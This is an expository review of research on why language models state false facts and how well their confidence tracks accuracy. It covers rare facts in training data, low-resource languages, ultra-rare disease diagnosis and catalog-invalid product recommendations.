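The researchers began with bigram models, which choose each item using only the one before it. Each fact was a film credit listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They drew 10,000 credits to train each model, varying how unevenly the credits repeated, and then had the model generate 10,000 of its own. A bigram model might correctly name an actor's co-star and then add a film in which only the co-star appeared, making the whole credit false.

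As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false credits rose from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration rose too, so the result is compatible with the theorem. At a monofact rate of 100%, a falsehood rate as low as 50% satisfies the bound only if miscalibration is at least about 0.44.

The number of different credits also changed with the monofact rate. If no credit appears exactly once, 10,000 draws contain at most 5,000 different credits, while at a rate of 100% they contain 10,000. A bigram model trained on more different credits has more ways to combine them wrongly, so some of the rise may come from the number of different facts rather than from how many appear once.

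Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned four pretrained transformers, two from the T5 family and two versions of GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. They used ordinary next-token training, without human preference data. Again, lower monofact rates led to fewer falsehoods.

The researchers then deliberately added miscalibration. In a T5-Small run with a monofact rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times during the last third of training. The rate of falsehoods fell by about 40%, and miscalibration rose and stayed higher. The model's accuracy when prompted for a specific fact stayed about the same, whereas it kept improving without the repetition.

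Results were much weaker for GPT-2, which is closer in design to current chatbots. Repetition late in training increased falsehoods, and early repetition reduced them by only 8% to 10%. For the T5 models, early repetition did not change the final rate of falsehoods. Miao and Kearns write that repetition significantly reduced falsehoods in six of eight configurations, but the significance tests they describe compare miscalibration before and after, not falsehoods.

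Repetition probably works by making a model write the repeated biographies more often, in place of less certain ones. This lowers the share of falsehoods in text that the model writes freely, but it does little to help someone who asks about a person outside the repeated 5%.

Miao and Kearns controlled how often each biography appeared in the training data and checked whether the model's most likely answer to a prompt was right. They did not report the probability of that answer, the only other number needed to compare confidence with accuracy at each frequency and see whether confidence falls enough for rare facts.

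### New statements and discoveries

Kalai and Vempala's theorem leaves open whether a model could avoid falsehoods by being miscalibrated. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that it can do so only by sticking to its training text. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements outside that text. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, almost every new statement is false, whether or not the model is calibrated.

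If there are at most $K$ true statements and $|U|$ unseen ones, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{share of false statements} \;\ge\; \text{innovation rate} \times \left(1 - \frac{K}{\delta |U|}\right).$$

With a million true statements, a billion unseen statements and $\delta = 0.01$, the factor in brackets is 0.9. If 20% of what the model writes is new, at least 18% of what it writes is false.

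Das and Srivastava also derive a bound from the missing mass that does not require unseen statements to have equal expected frequencies. Dropping that assumption makes the bound much weaker, because the missing mass is divided by $K+1$. With a million true statements and a missing mass of 20%, the bound guarantees only about one falsehood in 5 million statements, even for a perfectly calibrated model.

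*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the other assumption, that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. In chemistry, for instance, known materials make some unseen formulas more plausible than others. If a model's guesses among the plausible candidates have a 50% chance of being true, the model makes on average one discovery for each falsehood. At 10%, it makes one discovery for every nine falsehoods.

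They fine-tuned two post-trained models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, to propose materials with given elements and properties. An answer counted as a discovery if it gave the exact formula of a material that entered a public database after the training data was collected. The models made more discoveries when more of the training examples came from chemical systems (sets of elements) that appeared only once. In a further test of gpt-oss-20b on unseen materials from the same period as the training data, falsehoods increased as well. After three or five passes through the data instead of one, calibration error rose with the monofact rate, but discoveries no longer did.

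To check whether variety in the training data explained the result, the researchers held the data at 10,000 examples from 5,000 chemical systems. Discoveries still rose as the share of examples from systems seen once increased from 0 to 40%. But the other systems also went from two examples each to six, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of systems seen once.

The same reasoning applies to partly predictable rare facts, on which a model's error rate can be well below the monofact rate.

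### Facts a model has seen but not kept

A model can also get a fact wrong after reading it many times. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) treats limited memory as a source of error separate from gaps in the training text. It uses answers chosen completely at random, which leave no pattern to exploit. A random birthday takes about 8.5 bits to store, so a model with less memory than this per person must lose some of the birthdays it has seen. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited memory could explain the invented references that the monofact rate does not.

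Xu and colleagues describe Good-Turing estimation and memory limits as complementary explanations, but the two imply different levels of confidence in wrong answers. In Kalai and Vempala's argument, a model can be wrong about unseen facts because it gives a little probability to each of a vast number of statements. In Guo and Li's theory, a model with too little memory does best by giving some false claims the same high confidence as true ones. Researchers could test which matters more for rare facts by checking whether a base model assigns mostly low or mostly high probabilities to its wrong answers about people who appear once in its training text.

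## Questions in low-resource languages

A fact that appears thousands of times in a model's English training text may hardly ever appear in its Yoruba text, so whether a question tests rare knowledge can depend on the language it is asked in. Post-trained models were poorly calibrated on questions about people of some nationalities, even in English. A model may also have trouble understanding a question in a low-resource language, meaning one with little text online.

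### Scarce languages and scarce facts

A model may answer a question incorrectly in a low-resource language because it has seen too little of the language to understand the question, or too little text about the fact. Most multilingual tests don't distinguish between these causes.

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo 7B, a base model trained on mostly English text, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. For each fact in each language, they counted the training documents that contained both of the fact's names as written in that language. Across all the languages, the share of facts the model recalled correlated at 0.93 with the logarithm of this count. In Russian, it recalled nearly every fact with more than 1,000 documents. Low accuracy in a language therefore comes partly from how few documents in that language mention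 each fact.

The model also recalled some facts that were rare in a language, mostly because they were common in English. In Greek, for example, it recalled 190 facts that appeared in fewer than 483 documents, the count that best separated the facts it recalled from those it didn't. This transfer from English was limited and mostly involved names. The counts are less reliable for languages that share an alphabet, because words like "France" and "Paris" look the same in English and French. Liu and colleagues did not measure the model's confidence. Recording OLMo's token probabilities on the same questions would show whether it is equally well calibrated on facts with the same count in different languages.

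*MlingConf* (2024) compares calibration on general questions and on questions tied to a particular language, using English, Japanese, Chinese, French and Thai. Calibration on the general questions was best in English, but on the language-specific questions, confidence was most reliable in the language that the question concerned. So calibration seems to depend on which languages document a fact well, as well as on how much text a language has.

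Another test is to translate the question into English. If a model gets it right only then, the model had the fact and the problem was the language. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026) reports that translation helps more in lower-resource languages because it corrects misunderstandings of the question. English prompts greatly improved a Qwen model's accuracy in these languages, and often its calibration too. But mixing in a translation also made models miss some questions they had previously got right.

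### Early results

The first studies found higher calibration error in languages with little training text and in languages unlike English. In *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*, Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues (2022) studied mBERT and XLM-R, two models pretrained to fill in hidden words in about 100 languages. They fine-tuned both on English examples of four classification tasks, then tested them in other languages. On XNLI, XLM-R had an ECE of 0.073 in English, 0.133 on average in the other languages and 0.191 in Swahili. ECE correlated at −0.80 with the logarithm of the amount of pretraining text in each language and at −0.88 with the language's syntactic similarity to English. None of the four tasks required a model to recall facts.

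In *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in reading comprehension. They fine-tuned five multilingual models, including Llama 2 7B, on English questions about short passages, then tested them on translations into 11 other languages. Each passage contains the answer, so the rarity of the fact should matter little, and the results mainly reflect the scarcity of the language. ECE averaged 0.07 in English and 0.18 in the other languages, while accuracy fell from 68% in English to 44% in the others. ECE tended to be lower for languages with a larger share of the pretraining text (correlations of −0.31 to −0.72, depending on the model) and higher for languages whose syntax is further from English (0.56 to 0.77).

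These correlations cannot show whether corpus size or similarity to English matters more, because each test covered at most 15 languages, and languages with a lot of text online often resemble English. Fine-tuning only in English also caused some of the calibration error. With the same pretraining text, mBERT's average ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.056 when Yang and colleagues added translations of the training questions, but only to 0.122 when they added more English questions.

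### Base models in 42 languages

In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (January 2026), Huang, Lu and colleagues measured the calibration of three base models before any instruction tuning. They tested the models on translations of two exams. GlobalMMLU covers 42 languages with four options per question, and MMLU-ProX covers 29 languages with up to ten. To measure confidence, they scored the full text of each option and rescaled the scores to sum to one.

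On GlobalMMLU, ECE averaged 0.051 for Gemma 2 2B, 0.041 for Mistral 7B and 0.023 for Llama 3.1 8B. On the harder MMLU-ProX, the averages were 0.040, 0.150 and 0.143 respectively, so good calibration on one exam did not guarantee good calibration on the other.

The table compares English with the average across five African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Malagasy and Chichewa. The averages come from Huang and colleagues' GlobalMMLU results for each language. The tuned models are the base models after further training on Alpaca, a set of English instructions and responses.

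| Model | Language | Base accuracy / ECE | Tuned accuracy / ECE | Tuned ECE with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | English | 46% / 0.032 | 51% / 0.249 | 0.139 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Five African | 28% / 0.065 | 30% / 0.182 | 0.156 |
| Mistral 7B | English | 58% / 0.022 | 54% / 0.234 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B | Five African | 26% / 0.080 | 27% / 0.249 | 0.147 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 60% / 0.020 | 61% / 0.135 | 0.080 |
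| Llama 3.1 8B | Five African | 33% / 0.040 | 34% / 0.138 | 0.119 |

The base models' calibration error was two to four times as high in the African languages as in English, but still fairly small. Their confidence fell along with their accuracy. The entropy of Mistral's probabilities averaged 1.96 bits in Amharic, compared with 1.49 in English. Four equally likely options would give 2 bits.

However, low ECE is easy to achieve at this level of accuracy. A model that cannot read the question is perfectly calibrated if it gives each of the four options 25%. The results show that these base models mostly became unsure when they could not answer, which is useful, but provide little evidence about calibration on facts the models partly know.

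The small calibration error in Amharic was probably overconfidence. Mistral got 25.6% right, and confidence cannot fall below 25% with four options, so it could have been underconfident by at most 0.6 points on average. If its probabilities were typically 33%, 25%, 22% and 20%, their entropy would be 1.97 bits and the model would be overconfident by about 7 points, which matches its ECE of 0.072. Small random differences between the options are enough to cause this, because the model picks the most probable option. The direction is less certain for Llama, whose accuracy was higher in the other four African languages.

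### Tuning in English and label smoothing

Tuning on Alpaca raised ECE in the African languages by 0.10 to 0.17 and accuracy by no more than 2 percentage points. Huang and colleagues show the same pattern in Yoruba with two other tuning sets, neither of which contains Yoruba. Confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same, so the models became more overconfident.

ECE also rose in English, by 0.12 to 0.22, which was more than in the low-resource languages. The size of the increase depended on the tuning set, and the same set could affect two models differently. Averaged across all 42 languages, tuning on OpenHermes raised Mistral's ECE only from 0.041 to 0.053, but raised Gemma's from 0.051 to 0.317.

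Huang and colleagues tried to prevent this with label smoothing. With a smoothing rate of 0.1, the training target assigns 90% to the actual next token instead of 100% and divides the other 10% equally among all tokens. Training then penalizes a nearly certain model for giving the alternatives too little probability.

For Gemma tuned on OpenHermes, smoothing reduced average ECE from 0.317 to 0.044, slightly below the base model's, and left accuracy almost unchanged. It needed no examples in the low-resource languages. It helped less on Alpaca, and in Amharic it worsened Mistral's calibration, raising ECE from 0.144 to 0.204. Doubling the smoothing rate to 0.2 also cut Mistral's accuracy in English from 55% to 47%.

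Ahuja and colleagues had earlier combined label smoothing with temperature scaling, using only English data, and reduced XLM-R's average ECE in other XNLI languages from 0.133 to 0.049. Both studies mostly dealt with overconfident models. Smoothing lowers confidence whether or not it is too high, so it could worsen the calibration of an underconfident model.

### Post-trained models

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested eight models. At least seven were post-trained, and the listing for Olmo-3-7B could refer to a base or a post-trained model. Each model answered 1,000 MMLU questions in English and in each of 14 human translations, with eight solved examples in the same language before every question. Confidence was the probability the model gave to the letter of its chosen option.

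The table gives average ECE, accuracy and AUROC for the six models that have results for each language. The low-resource languages are Arabic, Bengali, Hindi, Indonesian, Swahili and Yoruba. Zhou and colleagues include English in their high-resource group, so the high-resource averages are recalculated here for the other eight languages.

| Model | English | Other high-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
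| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.046 / 61% / 0.80 | 0.238 / 45% / 0.66 | 0.230 / 36% / 0.61 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.207 / 57% / 0.75 | 0.247 / 51% / 0.70 | 0.296 / 38% / 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.239 / 54% / 0.74 | 0.308 / 32% / 0.65 | 0.388 / 15% / 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.158 / 66% / 0.78 | 0.168 / 54% / 0.78 | 0.271 / 35% / 0.60 |
| Phi-4 | 0.205 / 73% / 0.71 | 0.248 / 53% / 0.62 | 0.300 / 30% / 0.51 |
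| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 7B | 0.091 / 47% / 0.66 | 0.184 / 35% / 0.57 | 0.366 / 18% / 0.57 |

Llama's calibration differed mainly between English and all other languages. It was no worse in the low-resource languages than in German, Japanese and the other high-resource ones. The other five models, however, had higher ECE in the low-resource group.

Some of these averages include failures that have little to do with calibration. Mistral got 0.1% of the Bengali questions right, although guessing would score about 25%, so it was probably not answering in the expected format. Zhou and colleagues warn against interpreting calibration when accuracy is at or below chance. Without the 15 such cases among the 84 pairings of model and non-English language, ECE is higher in the low-resource languages for all six models, by 0.02 to 0.18.

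More multilingual pretraining may reduce the gap. Qwen2.5's pretraining text covers 29 languages, and its average ECE was 0.055 higher in other languages than in English. Qwen3's covers 119, and its difference was 0.016. But Qwen3 also had twice as much pretraining text overall.

Base models seem to have much smaller calibration errors than post-trained models in languages other than English. Across nine such languages covered by both studies, Huang and colleagues found an average ECE of 0.025 for the Llama 3.1 8B base model, while Zhou and colleagues found 0.248 for the post-trained version. Post-training may explain much of this difference, but the studies also measured confidence differently. When Zhou and colleagues scored the full text of each option, as Huang and colleagues did, the post-trained model's ECE was 0.201 in English and 0.270 in other languages. This method reduced the gap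 between English and other languages from 0.19 to 0.07, but the overall error remained high.

### The direction of the errors

The ECE figures above do not by themselves show whether a model was overconfident or underconfident. Zhou and colleagues also report average confidence for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shows that the model was underconfident.

| Languages | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
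|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.2% | 58.8% | −2.5 points |
| Other high-resource | 44.8% | 36.1% | −8.7 points |
| Low-resource | 36.3% | 32.3% | −4.0 points |

Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel out in these averages. In Bengali, average confidence (34.6%) was close to accuracy (35.2%), yet ECE was 0.249. Confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.58), so the model was probably overconfident on answers above about 35% confidence and underconfident on those below.

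The underconfidence may partly come from how Zhou and colleagues measured confidence. Average confidence was 24.0% in Japanese and 23.2% in Chinese, but if the probabilities of the four answer letters summed to one, the highest would always be at least 25%. Some probability must therefore have gone to other tokens. Dividing each letter's probability by the total for all four would raise confidence and could remove much of the apparent underconfidence.

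The same model was overconfident when it answered open-ended factual questions in Japanese. It got 18% of them right and had an ECE of 0.45, with confidence measured as the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Underconfidence can account for at most 0.18 of the ECE, because confidence cannot fall below zero, so overconfidence accounts for at least 0.27. The geometric mean can overstate confidence in the whole answer, and the scoring may have rejected correct names in unexpected spellings, so the true overconfidence may be smaller.

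Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident on the multiple-choice questions in English and other languages. Models also tend to be overconfident when they express their confidence in words. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o, a post-trained model, worded an answer with strong certainty, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. Mandarin is not a low-resource language, so a lack of text is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

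### Confidence from earlier layers

A language model processes its input through a series of layers and computes probabilities from the output of the last one. Zhou and colleagues also computed probabilities from earlier layers, and recorded the probability that each layer gave to the model's eventual answer. In English, calibration improved up to the last layer, but in most other languages it was best a few layers earlier, from about layer 24 of 32 in Llama, and then got worse.

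They suggest that the middle layers represent meaning in a form that languages share, while the last layers turn it into output and reflect training that was mainly in English. *Shared Doubt* (2026) supports the first part of this explanation. It reports that the middle layers contain information about whether an answer is correct, and that a small classifier trained on one language can use this information in others, though less well in languages more distant from the training language.

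The table shows average ECE and AUROC on separate MMLU questions. For each language, the method in the last two rows averages the probabilities from the layers that were better calibrated than the final layer.

| Source of confidence | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Aya Expanse 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.224 / 0.64 | 0.244 / 0.68 |
| Last layer, isotonic regression | 0.202 / 0.63 | 0.092 / 0.68 |
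| Best single layer for all languages | 0.143 / 0.71 | 0.176 / 0.67 |
| Layers chosen for each language | 0.060 / 0.73 | 0.114 / 0.68 |
| Layers chosen for each language, isotonic regression | 0.031 / 0.69 | 0.035 / 0.67 |

For Llama, ECE fell and AUROC rose, so the earlier layers helped separate right answers from wrong ones, which rescaling the last layer's confidence within a language cannot do. Aya's AUROC did not improve, and isotonic regression on its last layer gave a lower ECE than the choice of layers alone. The comparison in the bottom row also gives the new method an advantage, because the new method fits a separate correction for each language, while the last layer uses one correction for all languages.

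The improvement was smaller on open-ended factual questions. For Llama, choosing layers by language reduced average ECE outside English from 0.257 to 0.211 but raised it in English from 0.155 to 0.182. The method also needs labelled questions in each language. Zhou and colleagues used 1,000 and found that using 500 selected nearly the same layers, but even 500 could be hard to collect in a language with little text.

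### Low error with little useful confidence

In very low-resource languages, a model's confidence can be almost useless even when its ECE is low. Zhou and colleagues also tested Llama on Belebele, a reading test in 122 language variants that supplies the passage with each question. In Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya, ECE was 0.024, lower than the 0.040 in English. But Llama got only 32% of the questions right, compared with 88% in English, and it was about equally unsure of all its answers, so its AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.88 in English. Across the languages, AUROC rose with the amount of text online, with a rank correlation of 0.66.

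*Truth in Contrast* (2026) also found that several ways of measuring confidence in factual claims all separated true claims from false ones poorly in lower-resource languages. This makes good calibration much less useful in those languages.

Confidence may be even less useful when a question also requires knowledge that the prompt does not supply. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested whether low confidence in small post-trained models identified the errors that a larger model would correct, using questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. The AUROC averaged 0.61 on Belebele and 0.51, almost chance, on a short version of MMLU-ProX, where the small models were often highly confident in wrong answers. However, these averages include English, and MMLU-ProX also tests reasoning, so the difference does not isolate the effect of missing facts.

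### Problems with translated tests

A translated question can be harder for reasons unrelated to what a model knows. The translation may be wrong or ambiguous, and Hossen and colleagues cite evidence that translated tests keep cultural assumptions from the English originals. Zhou and colleagues raise this concern about *MlingConf*, which used machine translation.

Such faults can make a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model has 60% confidence and 60% accuracy on four-option questions in English, and translation leaves one question in ten answerable only by guessing. If its confidence stays the same, its accuracy falls to 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 25% = 56.5%, and it appears overconfident by 3.5 points. That is about as large as the base Llama model's entire ECE in the five African languages.

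Questions written originally in each language would avoid translation errors, but they would ask about different facts. Researchers would then need to match the questions by how often each fact appears in the training text. Otherwise, they could mistake a difference between facts for a difference between languages.

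## Rare diseases and little-known products

Systems built on language models commonly use an answer only if the model's confidence is above some threshold, and otherwise leave it out or pass it to a person. Two studies from August 2026 tested this rule on rare material, one on patients with rare diseases and the other on product recommendations.

### Diagnosing ultra-rare diseases

In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested models on published patient records with confirmed diagnoses. Each model received a list of a patient's findings, such as seizures or short stature, and returned five possible diseases in ranked order, with a stated confidence in each. Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the top-ranked disease was the confirmed one.

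Jiang and colleagues split the cases by how common the disease is. Ultra-rare diseases affect fewer than 10 people in a million, and less-rare ones affect at least 10. Doctors may write a great deal about a disease that few people have, so a disease that is rare among people may not be rare in text. The researchers could not see the models' training text, so they used the number of published cases in their collection as a rough substitute. Among diseases with similar numbers of cases, the models still did better on the less-rare ones. One version of this check had only 13 pairs of diseases.

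The most detailed calibration results are for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open, post-trained model with 32 billion parameters. Its developer says it aligns more closely with human preferences than earlier versions (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Qwen2.5-VL-32B*). Jiang and colleagues measured its confidence both as the percentage given in its output and as the average log-probability of its tokens.

| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Less-rare diseases | Ultra-rare diseases |
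|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40.6% | 4.3% |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| AUROC of token-probability confidence | 0.79 | 0.36 |

A model with 4% accuracy has almost no room to be underconfident, so an ECE of 0.73 means its average stated confidence on ultra-rare cases was roughly 70% to 77%. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level on less rare cases, its average confidence on those was about 83%. In that case, its confidence fell by no more than about 14 points between the two groups, while its accuracy fell by 36.

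One well-known disease, neurofibromatosis type 1, accounts for 35% of the less-rare cases and exaggerates the fall in accuracy from less-rare to ultra-rare diseases. When Jiang and colleagues gave every disease equal weight, the small models' accuracy on less-rare diseases dropped from about 40% to about 10%, which was still two to six times their accuracy on ultra-rare diseases.

The scoring also rejected some correct answers. A separate network matched each disease name to an entry in a catalog of genetic diseases. In the researchers' test on alternative names, it found the right entry for 40% of ultra-rare diseases and 50% of less-rare ones. If the network missed the 32B model's correct answers at the same rate, the model's true accuracy on ultra-rare cases would be about 11%, and the model would still be overconfident by more than 50 points. The ECE and AUROC figures use a looser rule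 that accepts any sufficiently similar name.

An AUROC of 0.36 means that token probabilities ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not. A system that kept the answers with the highest token probabilities would do worse than one that kept answers at random. This may be because the right answer to an ultra-rare case is an unfamiliar name made of improbable tokens, while a wrong answer may be a well-known name that is easy to complete. The model got only about 40 of 901 ultra-rare cases right, so the AUROC could be off by about 0.10 in either direction. Even so, the researchers' confidence interval lies entirely below 0.5.

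Tests on ordinary medical questions would not have revealed this problem. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that token probabilities had lower Brier scores than stated confidence in every model tested on a US medical exam. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) found that the stated confidence of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both post-trained, had an average ECE of only about 0.06 on another exam. Both exams list the possible answers, so a model never has to come up with the name of an obscure disease.

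### Good ranking with bad calibration

On the same ultra-rare cases, the 32B model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.905. This confidence was far too high, but it could still rank answers this well because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a model diagnoses 1,000 ultra-rare cases, gets 40 right, and uses only two levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
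|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 132 | 36 | 27% |
| 75% | 868 | 4 | 0.5% |

Most of the right answers are at the higher confidence level and most of the wrong ones are at the lower, which gives an AUROC of 0.90. But both confidence levels are much too high, so ECE is 0.74.

Isotonic regression fitted to these cases would replace 95% with 27% and 75% with 0.5%, which would remove the calibration error and leave the ranking unchanged. *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease* calls it a misconception that a model can improve its calibration or its ranking only by making the other worse.

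A clinic could not apply this correction, however, because it doesn't know that a patient has an ultra-rare disease until someone has diagnosed it. A trivia question about an obscure person at least contains the person's name, but in diagnosis the obscure name is the answer. A correction fitted to all patients together would leave the model overconfident on the ultra-rare cases.

For some smaller models, stated confidence did not usefully separate correct answers from incorrect ones on ultra-rare cases. Its AUROC was 0.57 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.51 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where 0.5 is chance.

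### A ceiling on useful answers

Good ranking and perfect calibration would still not let the 32B model answer many ultra-rare cases reliably, because it gets so few of them right. Suppose a model would correctly answer a share $p$ of all $N$ tail questions. A system that answers $M$ of them with accuracy of at least $t$ needs at least $tM$ right answers, and only $pN$ exist. Therefore

$$tM \le pN, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{M}{N} \le \frac{p}{t}.$$

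If $p$ is 3% and $t$ is 50%, the system can answer at most 6% of the questions. Out of 1,000 questions, the model gets 30 right, so a set of answers that is at least half right can include at most 30 wrong ones. Reaching the 6% limit requires a confidence score that ranks all 30 right answers in the top 60. At a target of 80%, the limit drops to 3.75%.

With $p$ at 4.3%, the 32B model could answer at most 8.6% of ultra-rare cases at 50% accuracy. It did much worse. It used so few different percentages that 140 cases, or 16% of the total, shared its highest confidence, and only 16% of those were right.

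Recalibration changes a model's confidence in its answers but not the answers, so it cannot raise the ceiling. A looser definition of success can raise it. Jiang and colleagues calculated that none of the eight small models could answer 10% of ultra-rare cases with 50% accuracy. If an answer counted as correct whenever the right disease appeared anywhere in the list of five, the ceiling would rule this out for only four of the models.

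A more accurate model helps more. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the much larger post-trained model, got 18.6% of ultra-rare cases right without reasoning first and 22.4% with reasoning, which gives ceilings of 37% and 45%. Its stated confidence could also help identify correct answers. Without reasoning, about 76% of the most confident tenth of its answers were right if ties in confidence are broken in its favor. With ties broken at random, only one of the three DeepSeek configurations tested still reached 50%.

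### Toys outside the catalog

The recommendation study, *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026), checked only whether a suggested product was in the catalog. It tested four post-trained models. Each received a user's 30 most recent items and suggested ten more, with a stated confidence from 0 to 100. One catalog contained 890,874 toys and games from Amazon. The models could not search it, and a real toy missing from it counted as invalid.

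Ravikumar held back one item for each user and grouped users by how popular that item was. The groups therefore reflect users' tastes, not the popularity of the toys the models suggested.

| Model | Users of more popular items: valid / ECE | Users of less popular items: valid / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 52.1% / 0.342 | 28.2% / 0.588 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.0% / 0.238 | 40.0% / 0.349 |

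Average confidence was nearly the same in both groups, at about 86% in the first and 87% in the second for Mistral, and about 74% and 75% for Claude. These figures are estimates that add ECE to the share of valid suggestions, which works well because the models were overconfident at every level plotted for Amazon as a whole.

Across all users, 50.7% of Mistral's suggestions were valid, which is possible only if the less popular group contained about 6% of users, or 18 of the 300. Claude's figures imply the same number. With so few people, the group's rates are uncertain by about 10 points either way, judging by how much results varied between users. Mistral's drop of 24 points is too large to be chance, but Claude's drop of 10 could be.

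The results also depend heavily on the method used to match suggestions to the catalog. Ravikumar labelled 201 suggestions by hand and found 49% of the Amazon ones in the catalog. A common fuzzy-matching rule, which accepts a title if it contains all the words of a shorter one, counted 94% of those same Amazon suggestions as matches, which would have made the models look underconfident. He instead had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare each suggestion with eight similar catalog entries. It misjudged 22% of the labelled Amazon items, but its false matches and missed matches nearly canceled out, so the overall rates should be about right.

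Ravikumar suspects that some of the miscalibration arose because the models rated how good a recommendation was instead of how likely the item was to be in the catalog. When he mentioned the catalog in prompts about local businesses on Yelp, Llama's average confidence rose from 75% to 86% and Claude's fell from 67% to 53%, though both gave more valid suggestions.

### Filtering by stated confidence

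Ravikumar then tried to remove invalid suggestions with a conformal procedure, which uses labelled examples to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. He set the threshold so that, for example, 90% of the valid suggestions made for 100 other users were above it. If new users resemble those 100, about 90% of their valid suggestions will pass too.

This guarantee does not limit how many invalid suggestions pass the filter. If a model makes 500 valid and 500 invalid suggestions, and its confidence scores are distributed the same way in both groups, the filter keeps 450 of each, so half of the remaining suggestions are still invalid.

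The real results were close to this. Across 48 combinations of model, catalog and threshold, filtering lowered the share of invalid suggestions by at most 1.65 percentage points. The median reduction was 0.02 points, and the share rose in 18 combinations. Labelling errors probably made the benefit on Amazon look smaller than it was, but a 22% error rate would reduce the measured benefit by a little under half, so the true improvement would still be at most about 3 points.

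Other conformal methods limit the chance that a system both answers and is wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) argues that accuracy among the answered questions is a more useful target. A system that answers 10% of questions and gets them all wrong would still meet a 10% limit. But targeting accuracy among answered questions doesn't help if the system's confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are right, because every confidence threshold then gives about the same accuracy.

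A model can also decline to answer on its own, without a threshold. Jung and Gonen compared how often eight models did so under different prompts. The rates for rare concepts correlated more strongly with those for invented concepts (0.755) than the rates for common concepts did (0.322). Making a model more cautious about invented concepts may therefore also make it decline more questions about rare but real ones.

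### Comparing findings with disease profiles

A confidence threshold works only if a system gets enough answers right and its confidence score separates them from wrong ones. The 32B model had too few right answers on ultra-rare diseases, and the recommenders' confidence did not separate valid suggestions from invalid ones. Jiang and colleagues built a retrieval system that does better in both respects. It compares a patient's findings with published profiles of 8,553 diseases, giving more weight to unusual findings, and it ranked the right disease first in 25.6% of ultra-rare cases.

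Its confidence is the gap between the scores of its top two diseases. The top score alone is a poor measure of confidence because it rises with the number of findings a doctor recorded. Suppose one patient has 30 findings and the top two diseases score 90 and 88, while another has 8 findings and they score 30 and 15. The second patient's top disease leads by 15 points rather than 2, even though its score is lower. Among the most confident tenth of ultra-rare cases, accuracy was 81% when the researchers measured confidence by the gap and 46% when they used the top score.

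They also combined retrieval with four of the small language models, keeping a model's diagnosis only if it was among the retriever's top five. Of the most confident tenth of diagnoses, 74% to 81% were then correct. When the same models used only their own answers and stated confidence, they were right on 2% to 18% of the cases they were most confident about.

This comparison probably favors retrieval. For 61% of ultra-rare cases, the publication that described the patient was also a source for the disease profile. The 25.6% accuracy figure already excludes findings supported only by that publication; with them included, accuracy was 49.4%. When the researchers excluded every finding the publication supported, even those with other sources, accuracy fell to 5.2%, and only 12% of the most confident tenth of answers were right. However, this stricter rule also removes genuine medical knowledge,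 and the retriever got 23% right on 243 ultra-rare cases from three independent collections. The language models may have had an advantage too, because their training text could include the same case reports.

Evidence from rare-disease diagnosis also favors systems that look things up, as the trivia experiments did. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 15 studies. Language models with retrieval, fine-tuning or multi-step tools ranked the right disease first in 52.5% of cases, compared with 35.4% for language models alone. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues rated every result at high risk of bias, mostly because the test cases might have been in the models' training data.

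The gap score tends to be larger when a doctor has recorded more findings, and none of the 217 patients with one or two findings had a score in the most confident tenth. Yet the retriever diagnosed 19% of them correctly, not much below the 24% for patients with 8 to 11 findings. A clinic that relied on the threshold would get no confident diagnoses for patients at an early stage of investigation.

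### How many patients a guarantee needs

Jiang and colleagues chose their threshold after seeing the results, so the 81% accuracy is an estimate, not a guarantee for new patients. To guarantee 80% accuracy with 90% confidence, a conformal procedure would need about 2,660 answered cases. If the system answers for a tenth of patients, that would require 26,600 patients with ultra-rare diseases, but the whole collection has only 4,780. The number is so large because the observed accuracy is only one point above the target. A target of 70% would require about 50 answered cases.

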